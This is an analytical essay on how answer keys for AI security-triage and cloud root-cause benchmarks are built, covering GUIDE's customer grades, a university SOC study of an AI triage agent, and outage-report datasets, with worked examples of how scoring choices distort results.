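GUIDE also has about 26,000 labels for the actions customers took on alerts. The paper's own model predicts which of three actions a customer took (containing a user account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine) and reaches an average macro-F1 of 0.99 across regions. Freitas and Gharib attribute this to the task's relative simplicity. In the region that GUIDE comes from, 86% of the recorded actions were account containments. The 26,000 labels cover under 2% of the alerts, because customers take no action on most of them. A high score therefore means that a system can identify which action a customer took, given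 that the customer took one. The test doesn't cover whether to act at all, which was the hard question at Colonial.

### How a grade gets into the record

Customers choose grades from a menu in Defender. *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) explained the options when Microsoft introduced the current version of the menu. The option "informational, expected activity", which includes security tests, is labelled a benign positive in GUIDE. According to the explanations, customers generally don't want to see false positives again, but should expect more alerts like the informational ones, in case a real attacker triggers them next time. The grade is therefore partly feedback to Microsoft about its detection rules.

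An analyst who grades an incident from the menu gives every alert in it the same grade. Defender also lists similar alerts, which the analyst can grade all at once, and shows how colleagues graded similar alerts in the past. These features save time, but one hasty decision can spread to dozens of alerts and then serve as a precedent for the next analyst. A million labels may therefore represent far fewer separate judgements.

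When the alerts in an incident have different grades, Freitas and Gharib's training software gives the incident the most common grade, choosing true positive in a tie. If an analyst marks one alert as a real attack and three others in the same incident as false positives, the software grades the incident as a false positive. The paper does not say whether GUIDE follows the same rule, but it probably does.

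Since April 2024, the product has also recommended grades to analysts. A similar dataset collected today would include decisions that analysts made after seeing the product's recommendation, which raises the same problem as incident reports written with AI.

Freitas and Gharib call the customers' grades "ground-truth" labels. They do not report having a second analyst regrade a sample or checking any grades against later forensic findings, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

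The paper comes closest to assessing the labels when it discusses the model's mistakes. Of these, 81.1% involve confusing benign positives with one of the other two grades. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads to inconsistent grading between and within SOCs. They may well be right, but the percentage is weak evidence for this, because benign positives make up more than half of the sample and would feature in most mistakes anyway. If mistakes fell on each pair of grades in proportion to the product of their sizes, about 85% would involve benign positives.

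### Opposite conventions

Microsoft's own documents are better evidence of inconsistent definitions, because an analyst could find support in them for giving the same alert any of the three grades. Suppose Defender correctly detects an authorised security test. Microsoft's *Manage incidents* tells the analyst to choose "informational, expected activity". Microsoft's guidance on false positives in Defender for Endpoint tells analysts to classify an accurate but benign alert as a true positive, and then suppress it. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), also from Microsoft, uses "false positive" for suspicious behaviour that turns out to be benign.

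Microsoft's products can also show different classifications for the same closed incident. SimBur999 (2022), a user of Microsoft's community forum, noticed that incidents closed as benign positives in Sentinel, the company's SIEM, appeared as true positives in its portal for cloud applications.

An invented example shows how this affects a score. Companies A and B have identical sets of 100 incidents, made up of 20 real attacks and 80 authorised scans. Both companies grade the attacks as true positives, but A grades every scan as a benign positive, while B grades every scan as a false positive. All three models below recognise every attack and every scan.

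| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades all scans as benign positives | 60% | 0.56 |
| Grades half of the scans each way, with the same half at both companies | 60% | 0.67 |
| Knows which convention each company follows | 100% | 1.00 |

A model given only the incident must give the same answer for a scan at A and the identical scan at B, and one of those answers will be wrong. However good it is at recognizing attacks, its accuracy cannot exceed 60% and its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.67. The cap in GUIDE must be much higher, because most harmless incidents are not disputed in this way, but nobody has measured it.

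GUIDE offers a way around the cap because every incident has an anonymous code for its organisation. Freitas and Gharib give their own model this information so that it can learn each SOC's tendencies. This is sensible in a product, whose customers want recommendations that match their own practice. In a benchmark, part of the score then depends on knowing how each organisation grades incidents. That knowledge won't transfer to a new customer, and a general-purpose language model that has seen none of a company's past grades won't have it. A fairer test of such a model would include a few dozen graded incidents from the same company with each question.

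A designer can also merge the two harmless grades and ask only whether an incident is an attack. In the example, all three models would then score 100%. In Freitas and Gharib's results, merging would remove less than half of the model's mistakes (266 of 614). In the other 348, the model mistook an attack for a harmless incident or the reverse.

Merging fails if a third company follows the Defender for Endpoint guidance and labels its 80 scans as true positives. The answer key would list 80 attacks that never happened, and a model that correctly cleared the scans would be scored as missing all 80. GUIDE has no field that distinguishes these cases from real attacks.

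### Incidents that nobody graded

GUIDE includes only incidents that have a grade. In Defender the default grade is "Not set", and Microsoft's instructions for managing Defender for Endpoint incidents say that analysts may leave it that way. The result is selective labelling, because incidents that nobody examined are left out of the test.

There are probably many of them. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report from internal measurements that organisations can face up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. The region GUIDE comes from had 4.7 million incidents in a two-week sample, but the dataset has about 1 million, and the 2024 paper does not explain the difference.

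Selective labelling would do little harm if analysts picked incidents at random, but the 2024 paper acknowledges some bias, because SOCs do not grade all types of incident. Let g be the share of incidents with a grade, a the system's accuracy on those, and u its accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × u

and the benchmark provides no information about u. Suppose that customers grade 49% of incidents and that a system is right on 93% of them. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere between 46% and 97%. The extremes are unlikely, but even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Analysts may skip incidents that are obviously routine, which a system would also find easy. They may equally skip low-severity incidents in which a careful intruder has left few traces, and those are the cases where an AI defender could add most.

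The same problem affects Microsoft's evaluation of a newer system, which looks for malicious activity that existing alerts have missed. Freitas and Gharib (2026) report a precision of 80.1%, based on 1,088 grades from 208 organisations over 120 days, although the system runs at tens of thousands of organisations. Customers who graded alerts may differ from those who didn't, and customers can't grade attacks the system failed to report.

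Requiring analysts to grade every incident does not solve this. Microsoft's guide to managing Sentinel incidents says that analysts must choose a classification before closing an incident, but one of the choices is "Undetermined". Some Sentinel incidents also close without an analyst. When Santana Mariano (2024) asked why, in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, a support moderator replied that Sentinel marks an incident as a benign positive when a user's own action has led to the risk being dismissed. The GUIDE paper does not mention whether the dataset includes such labels, which look like analysts' verdicts but did not come from analysts.

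A better remedy is to pay analysts to grade a random sample of the ungraded incidents. With 400 incidents, the designer could estimate u to within about five percentage points, provided the new grades are reliable. Only Microsoft and its customers could have done this for GUIDE, because Microsoft never released the ungraded incidents.

### Expert priority labels

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, July 2026) released a second set of labels for part of GUIDE. These labels rank incidents by how soon an analyst should look at them. Priority differs from triage, since a true positive may have little impact and can wait.

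The reviewers were security researchers. They worked on 499 organisations from the test file, each with at least 50 incidents and 10 different detection rules. For each organisation, they reviewed the whole queue and ranked the 20 incidents that deserved attention first, which produced 9,980 labels. They had the full security context from when Microsoft created GUIDE, not just the anonymised public version. They used a fixed rubric covering urgency, business impact, signs of an active or spreading attack, how much of the organisation was affected, sensitive assets, and whether anyone had already contained the threat. They did not see the rankings from any of the methods under test.

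The main measure is the share of a method's top ten that also appears in the experts' top ten.

| Method | Match with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 7.7% |
| Random order | 10.9% |
| Number of alerts | 28.1% |
| TF-IDF | 70.0% |
| BM25 | 96.3% |
| BM25 with a cap | 98.9% |

TF-IDF and BM25 are formulas that search engines use to rank documents. Here the documents are incidents, and the words are their detection rules and attack techniques. A feature that occurs in n of N past incidents has the weight log((N + 1) / (n + 1)), so a feature found in 100 of a million incidents weighs about four times as much as one found in 100,000. In BM25, each repeat of the same feature also adds less to the score than the one before. The cap limits how many rare features a single alert can contribute.

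For the top 20, the capped formula matches the experts on 99.8% of places, differing on only about 20 of the 9,980, even though the experts weighed business impact and containment while the formula used public fields such as the detection rule and attack technique. Perhaps the urgent incidents in GUIDE stand out so clearly that the detection rule alone identifies them, or perhaps the experts relied heavily on the same fields. On live queues from 1,000 organisations, where experts again supplied the reference, the capped formula matched only 79.3% of the top ten, and Microsoft's full system, which adds weights set by its security researchers, matched 92.8%. Freitas and colleagues attribute the gap between GUIDE and the live queues to GUIDE's age, because it predates many of the custom and third-party detections that make today's queues more varied and noisy.

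Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often two reviewers agreed before discussing a case. Freitas and colleagues say that disagreements were adjudicated, but they give neither the number of reviewers nor a rate of agreement. If two experts working separately would share only nine of their top ten, a simple formula that matches their final list 98.9% of the time probably reflects their habits as well as the real priorities. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring a method, but they may still think like the security researchers who worked closely with Microsoft to develop its ranking system.

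The benchmark also leaves little room for better systems to score higher. A new method can gain at most 1.1 points on the top ten, and because the answer key consists of reviewers' judgements, a gain of that size could come from imitating them more closely.

### What relabelling can repair

Expert review fixes some of the faults in customers' grades. Reviewers apply a single rubric instead of thousands of local conventions, and a reviewer who reads the whole queue does not copy a grade from one alert to the next. Freitas and colleagues also kept each organisation within one part of the new benchmark, so a method can't score higher by learning a company's habits in training.

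None of this has changed the triage grades. If the same reviewers regraded the incidents as true, benign or false positives, they could apply one definition throughout and correct the obvious mistakes. They would have more trouble with incidents that take local knowledge to grade. For example, whether an administrator had permission to copy a database at midnight may be recorded only in one of the customer's emails, or not at all.

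Outside researchers are in a worse position because they have almost nothing to check a grade against if they doubt it. To protect customers, Microsoft replaced names and addresses with random codes and added noise to the timestamps, so nobody else can look up an address or reconstruct the exact order of events. Ndichu and colleagues add that GUIDE does not record how long an analyst took or which searches they ran, does not identify the critical machines, and covers only two weeks, which is too short to show how threats and conventions change.

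The new labels are also limited to incidents that were already in GUIDE, so no reviewer's top 20 can include an urgent incident that every analyst ignored or an attack that raised no alert. The size requirements also removed the smaller organisations, leaving about 8% of the original 6,100.

Analysts who know the network are best placed to correct a triage grade, and they need to do it while the logs still exist and someone remembers who was authorised to do what. A single SOC can feasibly do this, especially if its analysts only revisit the cases where an AI system reached a different verdict.

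## A university security team: when the AI and the analysts disagree

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) documents disagreements between an AI agent and human analysts in a large university's security operations center (SOC). Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida took part in 14 months of fieldwork there, during which they worked as tier-1 analysts and built the agent to help with triage. Other analysts used it on live tickets during the last four months, and the researchers compared the agent's verdict on each ticket with the one the analyst filed.

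### How the agent worked

The SOC employed 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, along with two full-time analysts and two managers. A typical alert there flags suspicious traffic between a machine on the university network and an outside address. The analyst checks the outside address against threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine, uses the network's address records to identify the device, and finds out who owns it. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

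The agent follows the same steps. It is a language model that works out what information it still needs, calls a tool to get it, and repeats this until it can write a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation. For most of the study the model was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC, so sensitive data never left the network. The agent can read data but not change anything. An analyst can question it, give it more information, edit its instructions or run it again before deciding what to file.

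At first the agent reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in four weeks. On 28 May 2026 the researchers added screenshots of the page behind each lookup. Use then rose, reaching 65% of the SOC's tickets in the busiest week. Banstola and colleagues think the screenshots helped because analysts can check them at a glance and a text-only model can't fabricate them.

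### The 108 tickets

The comparison covers 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the agent up to 31 July. Two researchers independently coded how each analyst had used the agent's draft. On the last 78 tickets they agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 coding decisions, so they could reliably tell how a draft had been used. Their agreement does not show whether the analyst's verdict was correct.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
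|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The verdicts match on 72 tickets. On 29, one side was uncertain and the other was not. On the remaining 7, the agent classified the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

Banstola and colleagues state that the verdicts in this table sometimes reflect judgement calls rather than an absolute ground truth. They therefore say it is not a confusion matrix, the usual table for comparing a system's answers with the correct ones. Read as a confusion matrix, it would show seven false alarms by the agent, but when the researchers reviewed them, they found one clear error and six cases that could be judged either way.

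In the clear error, a Windows computer contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. The detection rule flags such visits because some data-stealing malware uses these sites, and the alert linked to a page about one of these programs as background. The agent reported that program as if it were on the computer, even though its own search had found no matching activity there.

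### Knowledge that is not in the logs

Of the 26 tickets that the agent left uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers tunnels that make a program on a private computer reachable from outside. A tunnel's web address normally begins with four common words, and the rule fires when such an address appears in network traffic. One of these alerts includes a note that a hacking group called BlueAlpha uses the tunnels to control machines, and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

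The analysts settled these alerts using a base rate. Students on this network run their own devices, and it is common for them to set up tunnels. The agent had no tool that could provide this information, so Banstola and colleagues attribute its hesitation to a missing prior rather than bad reasoning. If the analysts were right, these tickets are benign positives, which the study's three-way coding groups with plain false alarms.

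The base rate is a good reason to close the tickets, but it doesn't establish that all 15 tunnels were harmless. If an attacker is behind 1 in 200 tunnels on such a network, closing any one alert may be reasonable, but the chance that at least one of the 15 is an attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%. The ticket for an attack would look like the others. A benchmark designer can use these tickets to test whether a system makes the same decision as the analysts, but not as confirmation that all 15 tunnels were harmless.

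They are also closer to one judgement repeated 15 times than to 15 separate judgements. If a sentence about student tunnels in the agent's instructions had led it to close all 15, its rate of exact matches with the analysts would have risen from 67% to 81%.

Much knowledge of this kind is unwritten. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier paper on the team's fieldwork, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe analysts relying on undocumented knowledge they had picked up on the job. A designer can ask the analysts to write it down and give it to every system under test, but someone should check it first. During the field study, the agent received a message stating that nothing ending in the university's own domain name is malicious. Taken literally, this would clear an intruder working from a hijacked university server. The agent received another message telling it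 to change its report to recommend blocking the tunnel domain, so some analysts may have been more concerned about tunnels than others.

An agent could instead estimate the base rate from how analysts closed earlier tunnel tickets, but it would then miss anything they routinely missed.

### What counts as malicious

Four of the seven outright conflicts concerned incoming traffic that the firewall had dropped. Its content matched signatures for software attackers use to control machines, and it came from addresses belonging to cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The agent noted that the reputation services had not flagged the senders, but still classed the traffic as malicious. The analysts closed the tickets as benign because the traffic had not got through.

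The two sides agreed on what had happened, but "malicious" can refer to what the sender intended, whether the network was harmed, or whether anyone needs to respond. The agent's verdict is plausible in the first sense and the analysts' in the other two. A clean reputation is weak evidence of the sender's intentions, since almost anyone can rent a server from a cloud provider.

Official definitions don't resolve the matter. In explaining its Defender menu, Microsoft defines a true positive as an alert that accurately indicates a real threat and that the customer wants to receive in future. An alert about a blocked attack can meet the first condition but not the second. Practice within the SOC also seems to have varied. On at least one other ticket where the firewall had already dropped the traffic, the analyst deleted the agent's recommendation as unnecessary but kept the verdict of malicious.

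A designer can avoid the dispute by asking separately whether the sender was hostile, whether the traffic reached its target, and whether anyone needs to act. The agent and the analysts might well have given the same three answers on all four tickets. The title of Yang and colleagues' Illinois study similarly distinguishes true attacks from attack attempts.

### How far the score moves

Banstola and colleagues do not give the agent an accuracy score. To calculate one from the same 108 tickets, a designer would have to decide how to treat uncertain verdicts and judgement calls.

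| Scoring rule | Tickets counted | Credited to the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, with "uncertain" as an ordinary answer | 108 | 72 | 67% |
| Exact match, without the six judgement calls | 102 | 72 | 71% |
| Half a point when only one side is uncertain | 108 | 86.5 | 80% |
| Without any ticket on which either side is uncertain | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Only outright conflicts count as errors | 108 | 101 | 94% |
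| Without uncertain tickets or judgement calls | 61 | 60 | 98% |

The first rule makes the agent look little better than a program that does nothing. A program that closed every ticket as benign would match the analysts on 71 tickets, one fewer than the agent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

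With these totals, chance agreement is 34%, so the agent's kappa is 0.50. The program's is 0.

Leaving out uncertain tickets separates the two more clearly, but it lets a system score 100% by answering only the easiest ticket. A designer who uses this rule should also publish the share of tickets on which the system gave a definite answer. The agent gave one on 68 of 108 tickets, or 63%.

The 98% figure is the hardest to defend. The researchers looked for judgement calls only among the outright conflicts, and did so after seeing both verdicts. Some of the 60 matching tickets may have been just as open to dispute, and on others the AI and the analysts may both have been wrong.

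The first row in the comparison of verdicts matters most to a SOC that wants the agent to close tickets on its own. Analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts, but their judgments were not independent, because they could read the agent's reasons for clearing a ticket before they closed it. Even 38 independent checks on a random sample would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

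### How a draft gets into the record

Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the agent's accuracy, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to run through the agent and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. Three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The SOC's managers gave only more experienced staff access to the agent, and its instructions changed during the study. The results therefore don't give an accuracy rate for the SOC's whole queue.

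The agent's drafts also shaped the SOC's records. Analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets, and on 35 they filed it almost word for word. On 26 tickets they deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign, so later readers of those reports will not know that the agent had doubts.

The analysts edited the agent's drafts rather than simply copying them, and struck out the recommended action on 34 tickets. On one of the tunnel tickets, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address in the draft had come from, and it turned out the agent had made it up. If nobody had asked, the invented address could have entered the record looking like any other finding.

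An invented example shows what happens if a designer later uses such reports as the reference. An agent is wrong on 20 of 100 tickets. Analysts correct half of its mistakes and leave its correct verdicts alone, so the record contains 10 errors, all of them the agent's. Scored against that record, the agent gets 90%, though its true accuracy is 80%. A perfect new system also gets 90%. If the analysts had corrected only 5 of the 20 mistakes, the agent would score 95% and the perfect system 85%.

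Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment on a different task. Five crowdworkers assigned themes to each quotation from community discussions about health and vaccines, and the majority vote decided the labels. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who saw its suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so the effect on security analysts may be smaller.

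In the experiment, unanimous support for GPT-4's suggestions was much more common when people saw them, so high agreement among reviewers is not evidence of a clean reference. Llama 3.1, a different model, also scored higher when Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference (0.62) instead of the unaided human labels (0.44). *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites a study in which a model's suggestions made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

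A SOC can protect part of its record by having analysts enter a verdict on a random share of tickets before they open the AI's draft. It should also keep the original draft and note which model wrote it. This is easier to arrange early, before analysts come to rely on the tool. Towards the end of the field study, one of the most frequent users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

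### Twenty disputed permissions

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, July 2026) examines which permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, an AI agent needs for an office task. A language model labelled 600 invented tasks. In the study's first check, one expert relabelled 60 of them without seeing the model's labels, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare.

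The expert then reviewed 20 disagreements, this time with the model's justifications in view, and attributed 10 to human error and 8 to the model. The other 2 were ambiguous. (Noyan describes the 20 as tasks, but the published agreement rate of 97.1% fits 20 single decisions.)

Correcting the reference raised the share of tasks on which the model got every permission right from 68% to 85%. A risk-weighted measure of wrongly granted permissions fell from 15 to 2, so most of the model's apparently dangerous choices had looked dangerous only because the human labels were wrong.

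The review has weaknesses, which Noyan partly acknowledges. The expert who made the original labels also settled the disputes, and may have defended some labels out of pride or given up others because only the model had supplied an argument. The expert also reviewed only disagreements, so the review could raise the model's score but not lower it.

A designer also can't assume that half of all disagreements are human errors. When the same study compared human and model ratings of how sensitive each task's data was, the review favoured the human in 17 of 24 disagreements and the model in 6. In the university SOC, six of the seven outright conflicts stayed unresolved. The permission labels were based on a written company policy and labelling rules, whereas the SOC's agent and analysts had no shared definition of "malicious".

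### A sound way to settle disagreements

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) offers a better model for adjudication. To find out which automatic scoring methods could be trusted to judge AI customer-service agents, Im built a reference set of human judgments on 120 conversations. Two annotators worked separately, without seeing any scoring method's verdict, from identical packets containing the company's policy, the full transcript and the changes the agent had made to the database. For each conversation, they answered separate questions about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone.

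The annotators differed on at least one question in 62 conversations. They met to resolve these disagreements, wrote down a reason for each decision, and kept their original labels. Im chose the annotated conversations to cover the different patterns of agreement and disagreement among the scoring methods, and weighted them to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study.

One weakness of the procedure is that it required a final yes or no for every question, which makes the policy compliance labels look as reliable as the rest. The annotators initially gave the same answer on policy compliance only 65% of the time. After a meeting to clarify the definition, this rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31.

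*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that making reviewers choose a single answer can hide their uncertainty. Two reviewers who find both answers reasonable may pick different ones and appear to disagree, or pick the same one out of habit and appear certain. The remedy is to let reviewers mark every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as raters of toxic comments. The usual validation method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity.

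In a SOC, "undecidable" should cover two situations that are scored differently. When evidence is missing, as when nobody can establish who set up a tunnel, "uncertain" is the correct answer to the factual question, and a system that gives a confident verdict should lose points. When the evidence is complete but the definition allows either verdict, as with the blocked traffic, the designer should accept both or rewrite the question. Reviewers could apply this distinction to the 26 tickets that analysts closed despite the agent's doubts, to tell whether the agent had been too hesitant or the analysts too sure.

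Reviewers also need evidence beyond what the agent chose to collect. In a test from Banstola and colleagues' earlier paper, an alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent relied on the matching signature and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The person handling the ticket told it to examine the traffic, which turned out to be a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. Reviewers who saw only the evidence the agent first collected would probably have repeated its mistake. The packet should therefore contain the raw logs and a list of relevant local facts, but not the agent's draft or the analyst's closing report. The agent's score should be based on its first verdict, before anyone corrects it.

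The best reviewers know the network but did not handle the ticket. In a SOC of ten people, some will remember the case anyway, so at least one reviewer should come from outside. An outsider who reaches a different verdict can also reveal a local habit that the staff no longer notice.

There are only 108 tickets, so the reviewers can judge all of them. At 15 minutes each, which is typical of the analysts' own estimates for manual work, this would take each reviewer 27 hours. For a larger set, they can review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, but a sample that is too small can miss errors. If reviewers checked 24 of the 72 matching tickets and found nothing wrong, the other 48 could still contain several errors. If seven of the 72 were wrong, a random sample of 24 would have about a 5% chance of missing all seven.

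## Cloud outage reports and root-cause labels as answer keys

After an incident, engineers who run cloud services also write down what went wrong. Researchers have turned these explanations into benchmarks for root cause analysis, the task of finding the fault that started a failure. Most of the incidents are reliability failures, such as a bad configuration change or an overloaded server, not attacks. The benchmarks raise the same problem as SOC tickets, because a person's written explanation becomes the answer key.

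Other benchmarks use deliberately introduced faults, so the designers know the cause. Even then, a system may be unable to work out the cause from the evidence it receives, or may name the right cause without finding the evidence for it.

### Public outage reports

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compiles 950 public reports on outages at Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Google Workspace. The researchers considered nine providers but dropped three whose reports mostly gave too little detail about causes and fixes, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports. They also discarded reports that announced the end of an outage without explaining it. The benchmark therefore covers only outages that the provider was willing to explain, much as GUIDE covers only incidents that a customer graded.

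Two authors read each report separately and marked the passages that described the symptoms, the root cause and the mitigation (what engineers did to restore the service). They kept the original wording and resolved disagreements by discussion. Because providers write these reports after the event, the authors also deleted sentences that revealed the cause or the fix. GPT-4.1 then condensed the description of the symptoms. The system under test had to supply the cause and the mitigation from that text and the title, without any logs or measurements.

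On the three main text fields, the two readers' kappa was between 0.89 and 0.91 for Azure and the two Google services, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supplied 573 of the 950 reports. These figures measure only how consistently two people read the same report. If a provider's engineers had blamed the wrong component, two careful readers would both copy the mistake, and kappa would count that as agreement.

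Tran and colleagues warn that the reference causes reflect what engineers chose to document "under operational and disclosure constraints" and may leave out some contributing factors. A company may not want to publish details that would help an attacker or support a customer's claim for compensation.

### Scoring an explanation by its words

One of the Google Workspace reports covers an outage on 27 April 2022, when Gmail delayed or rejected messages for about an hour. The reference root cause is 53 words long. The first 20 words describe an unspecified configuration change that "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". The other 33 describe the delayed and rejected messages, in almost the same words as the report's section on customer impact.

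Tran and colleagues score answers partly by word overlap. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form it is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of that sequence and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The table applies the formula to three possible answers about Gmail. The third describes an invented fault, but suppose that it is what really happened.

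| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The last two sentences of the impact section, copied word for word | 0.71 |
| "A configuration change affected how Gmail manages traffic" | 0.23 |
| "A configuration change sent most incoming mail to one data centre, which ran out of capacity" | 0.12 |

The answer that names no cause scores highest, and the most informative answer scores lowest. Google's engineers did not mention a data centre, so mentioning one makes the answer longer without matching anything they wrote.

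Exact copying is unlikely in CloudIR-Bench because systems receive only the condensed text, but Tran and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. Many reference causes have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect. Models repeat A, which they were given, and get B wrong. For five and a half hours in July 2022, for example, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model gave the cause as a "backend service, API, or database" and still scored well because its answer included phrases such as "file upload".

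Tran and colleagues checked three models' answers on 25 randomly chosen incidents from each of the five services. They accepted 99 of 375 root causes, or 26%, and found only 7 of them precise. They also accepted 26% of the mitigations. GPT-4.1 did much better than Qwen3-32B on mitigations, with 49 correct out of 125 against 28. BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares meanings instead of exact words, did not reflect this difference. When Tran and colleagues scored each model's most confident answer across the full dataset, the two models' BERTScores differed by less than one point out of 100 on every service, and Qwen3-32B was ahead on three. GPT-4.1 scored higher on the word-overlap measures for these answers, but by less than three points.

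The manual review is a better guide than the automatic scores, but it also measures agreement with the provider's report. A model that correctly identified a cause the provider had withheld would still be marked wrong. The reviewers also marked 16 answers incorrect because the model declined to name a cause for lack of evidence. Declining would have been reasonable in the Gmail case, because the published symptoms were little more than late or bounced mail, and nobody could deduce a configuration change from that. A model could name that cause by guessing, since such changes often cause outages, or by recalling the report, which has been on a public web page since 2022.

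### Working backwards from the label

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, replaces prose with labels that a program can check. It has 335 cases from three systems: an online shop called Market (148 cases), a bank (136) and a telecoms company (51). Each label gives the component that failed, the reason it failed and when the fault began. The system being tested receives about 2 gigabytes of telemetry covering a 30-minute window and must give one or more of these three items. The component and reason must match entries on fixed lists, and the time must be within 60 seconds of the labelled time.

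A case's score is the share of requested items that are correct. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) points out that the published score also depends on choices that benchmark designers make only in their code, such as which cases to count and what to do when a system crashes.

Systems have done badly on OpenRCA, which could mean that they reason poorly or that the telemetry does not reveal the cause. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to tell which. They studied 70 cases from one of Market's two deployments. Their own agent, based on GPT-5.2, had got every requested item right in only 12 of them. They then gave a second agent, based on the same model, the correct label and the first agent's reasoning, and had it search for a path from the evidence to the label. A failure counted as a reasoning gap if the available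 sources contained the necessary signal, and as data ambiguity if none did.

| Item | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, 120 of the 130 errors were reasoning gaps. In one, the shop's shipping service was reading enormous amounts of data from disk. The first agent noticed the "very large" reads and got the start time right, but it dismissed shipping because the checkout service's trouble had started earlier. It blamed checkout, whose disk reads were about 155 times smaller.

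Two site reliability engineers checked a sample of 30 errors, made up of all 10 data ambiguities and 20 randomly chosen reasoning gaps. They worked at the same company as Gopal and Krishnan but were not involved in writing the paper, and they did not see the second agent's verdicts. Kappa was 0.70 between one engineer and the agent, 0.92 between the other engineer and the agent, and 0.63 between the two engineers. The margins of error are wide with so few items, so the check shows only that the agent's verdicts were not unusual. The engineers disagreed mostly about one type of fault, in which a program stops and restarts, because only one of them thought the measurements showed a recognisable restart.

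Gopal and Krishnan call their count of data ambiguity a lower bound, because the second agent knew the answer. Suppose two components behave equally strangely in the same half-hour, and the label names the first. An auditor who knows the label will find the first component's strange readings, connect them to the failure and conclude that the evidence was there. If the label had named the second component, the same auditor could have made an equally good case for it. The audit would record a reasoning gap either way, even though the evidence doesn't favor either component.

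This could have happened often, since the labelled component had unusual readings in 69 of the 70 cases. The engineers also saw the labels, so their check does not remove the bias. A designer could measure the bias by giving the auditor false labels in some cases and counting how often it finds a path to them.

An error in the opposite direction is also possible. Gopal and Krishnan filtered the measurements through fixed thresholds before either agent saw them. In the only case they classed as ambiguous on every item, the fault was that the shop's cart service had to keep resending data over the network. The telemetry measured resent data, but the threshold was the same for every machine and did not flag those running the cart service. A more sensitive filter might have revealed the cause.

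A further experiment suggests that many of the reasoning gaps were real. Gopal and Krishnan turned the audit of the 70 cases into written rules for recognising each type of fault, and gave the rules to the first agent on Market's other deployment. It then solved 28 of 78 cases, up from 11. The rules could not have helped the agent find a cause that left no trace in the telemetry, so it had probably been overlooking usable evidence. But the rules derive from the benchmark's labels, so part of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark's designers label faults.

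### True labels that nobody could infer

In Market, someone deliberately caused each fault, so there is little doubt about what happened. The label can still be impossible to infer, for example if the fault had no visible effect. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on Kubernetes, software that runs a large application's many small programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes repairs or works around some faults by itself. For instance, if a designer bars programs from one machine, Kubernetes may start them on another. Wang and colleagues therefore tested all 800 planned faults in a live system and rejected 46 that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Without this test, the benchmark would have included 46 cases whose labels were correct but could not be reliably inferred from the evidence.

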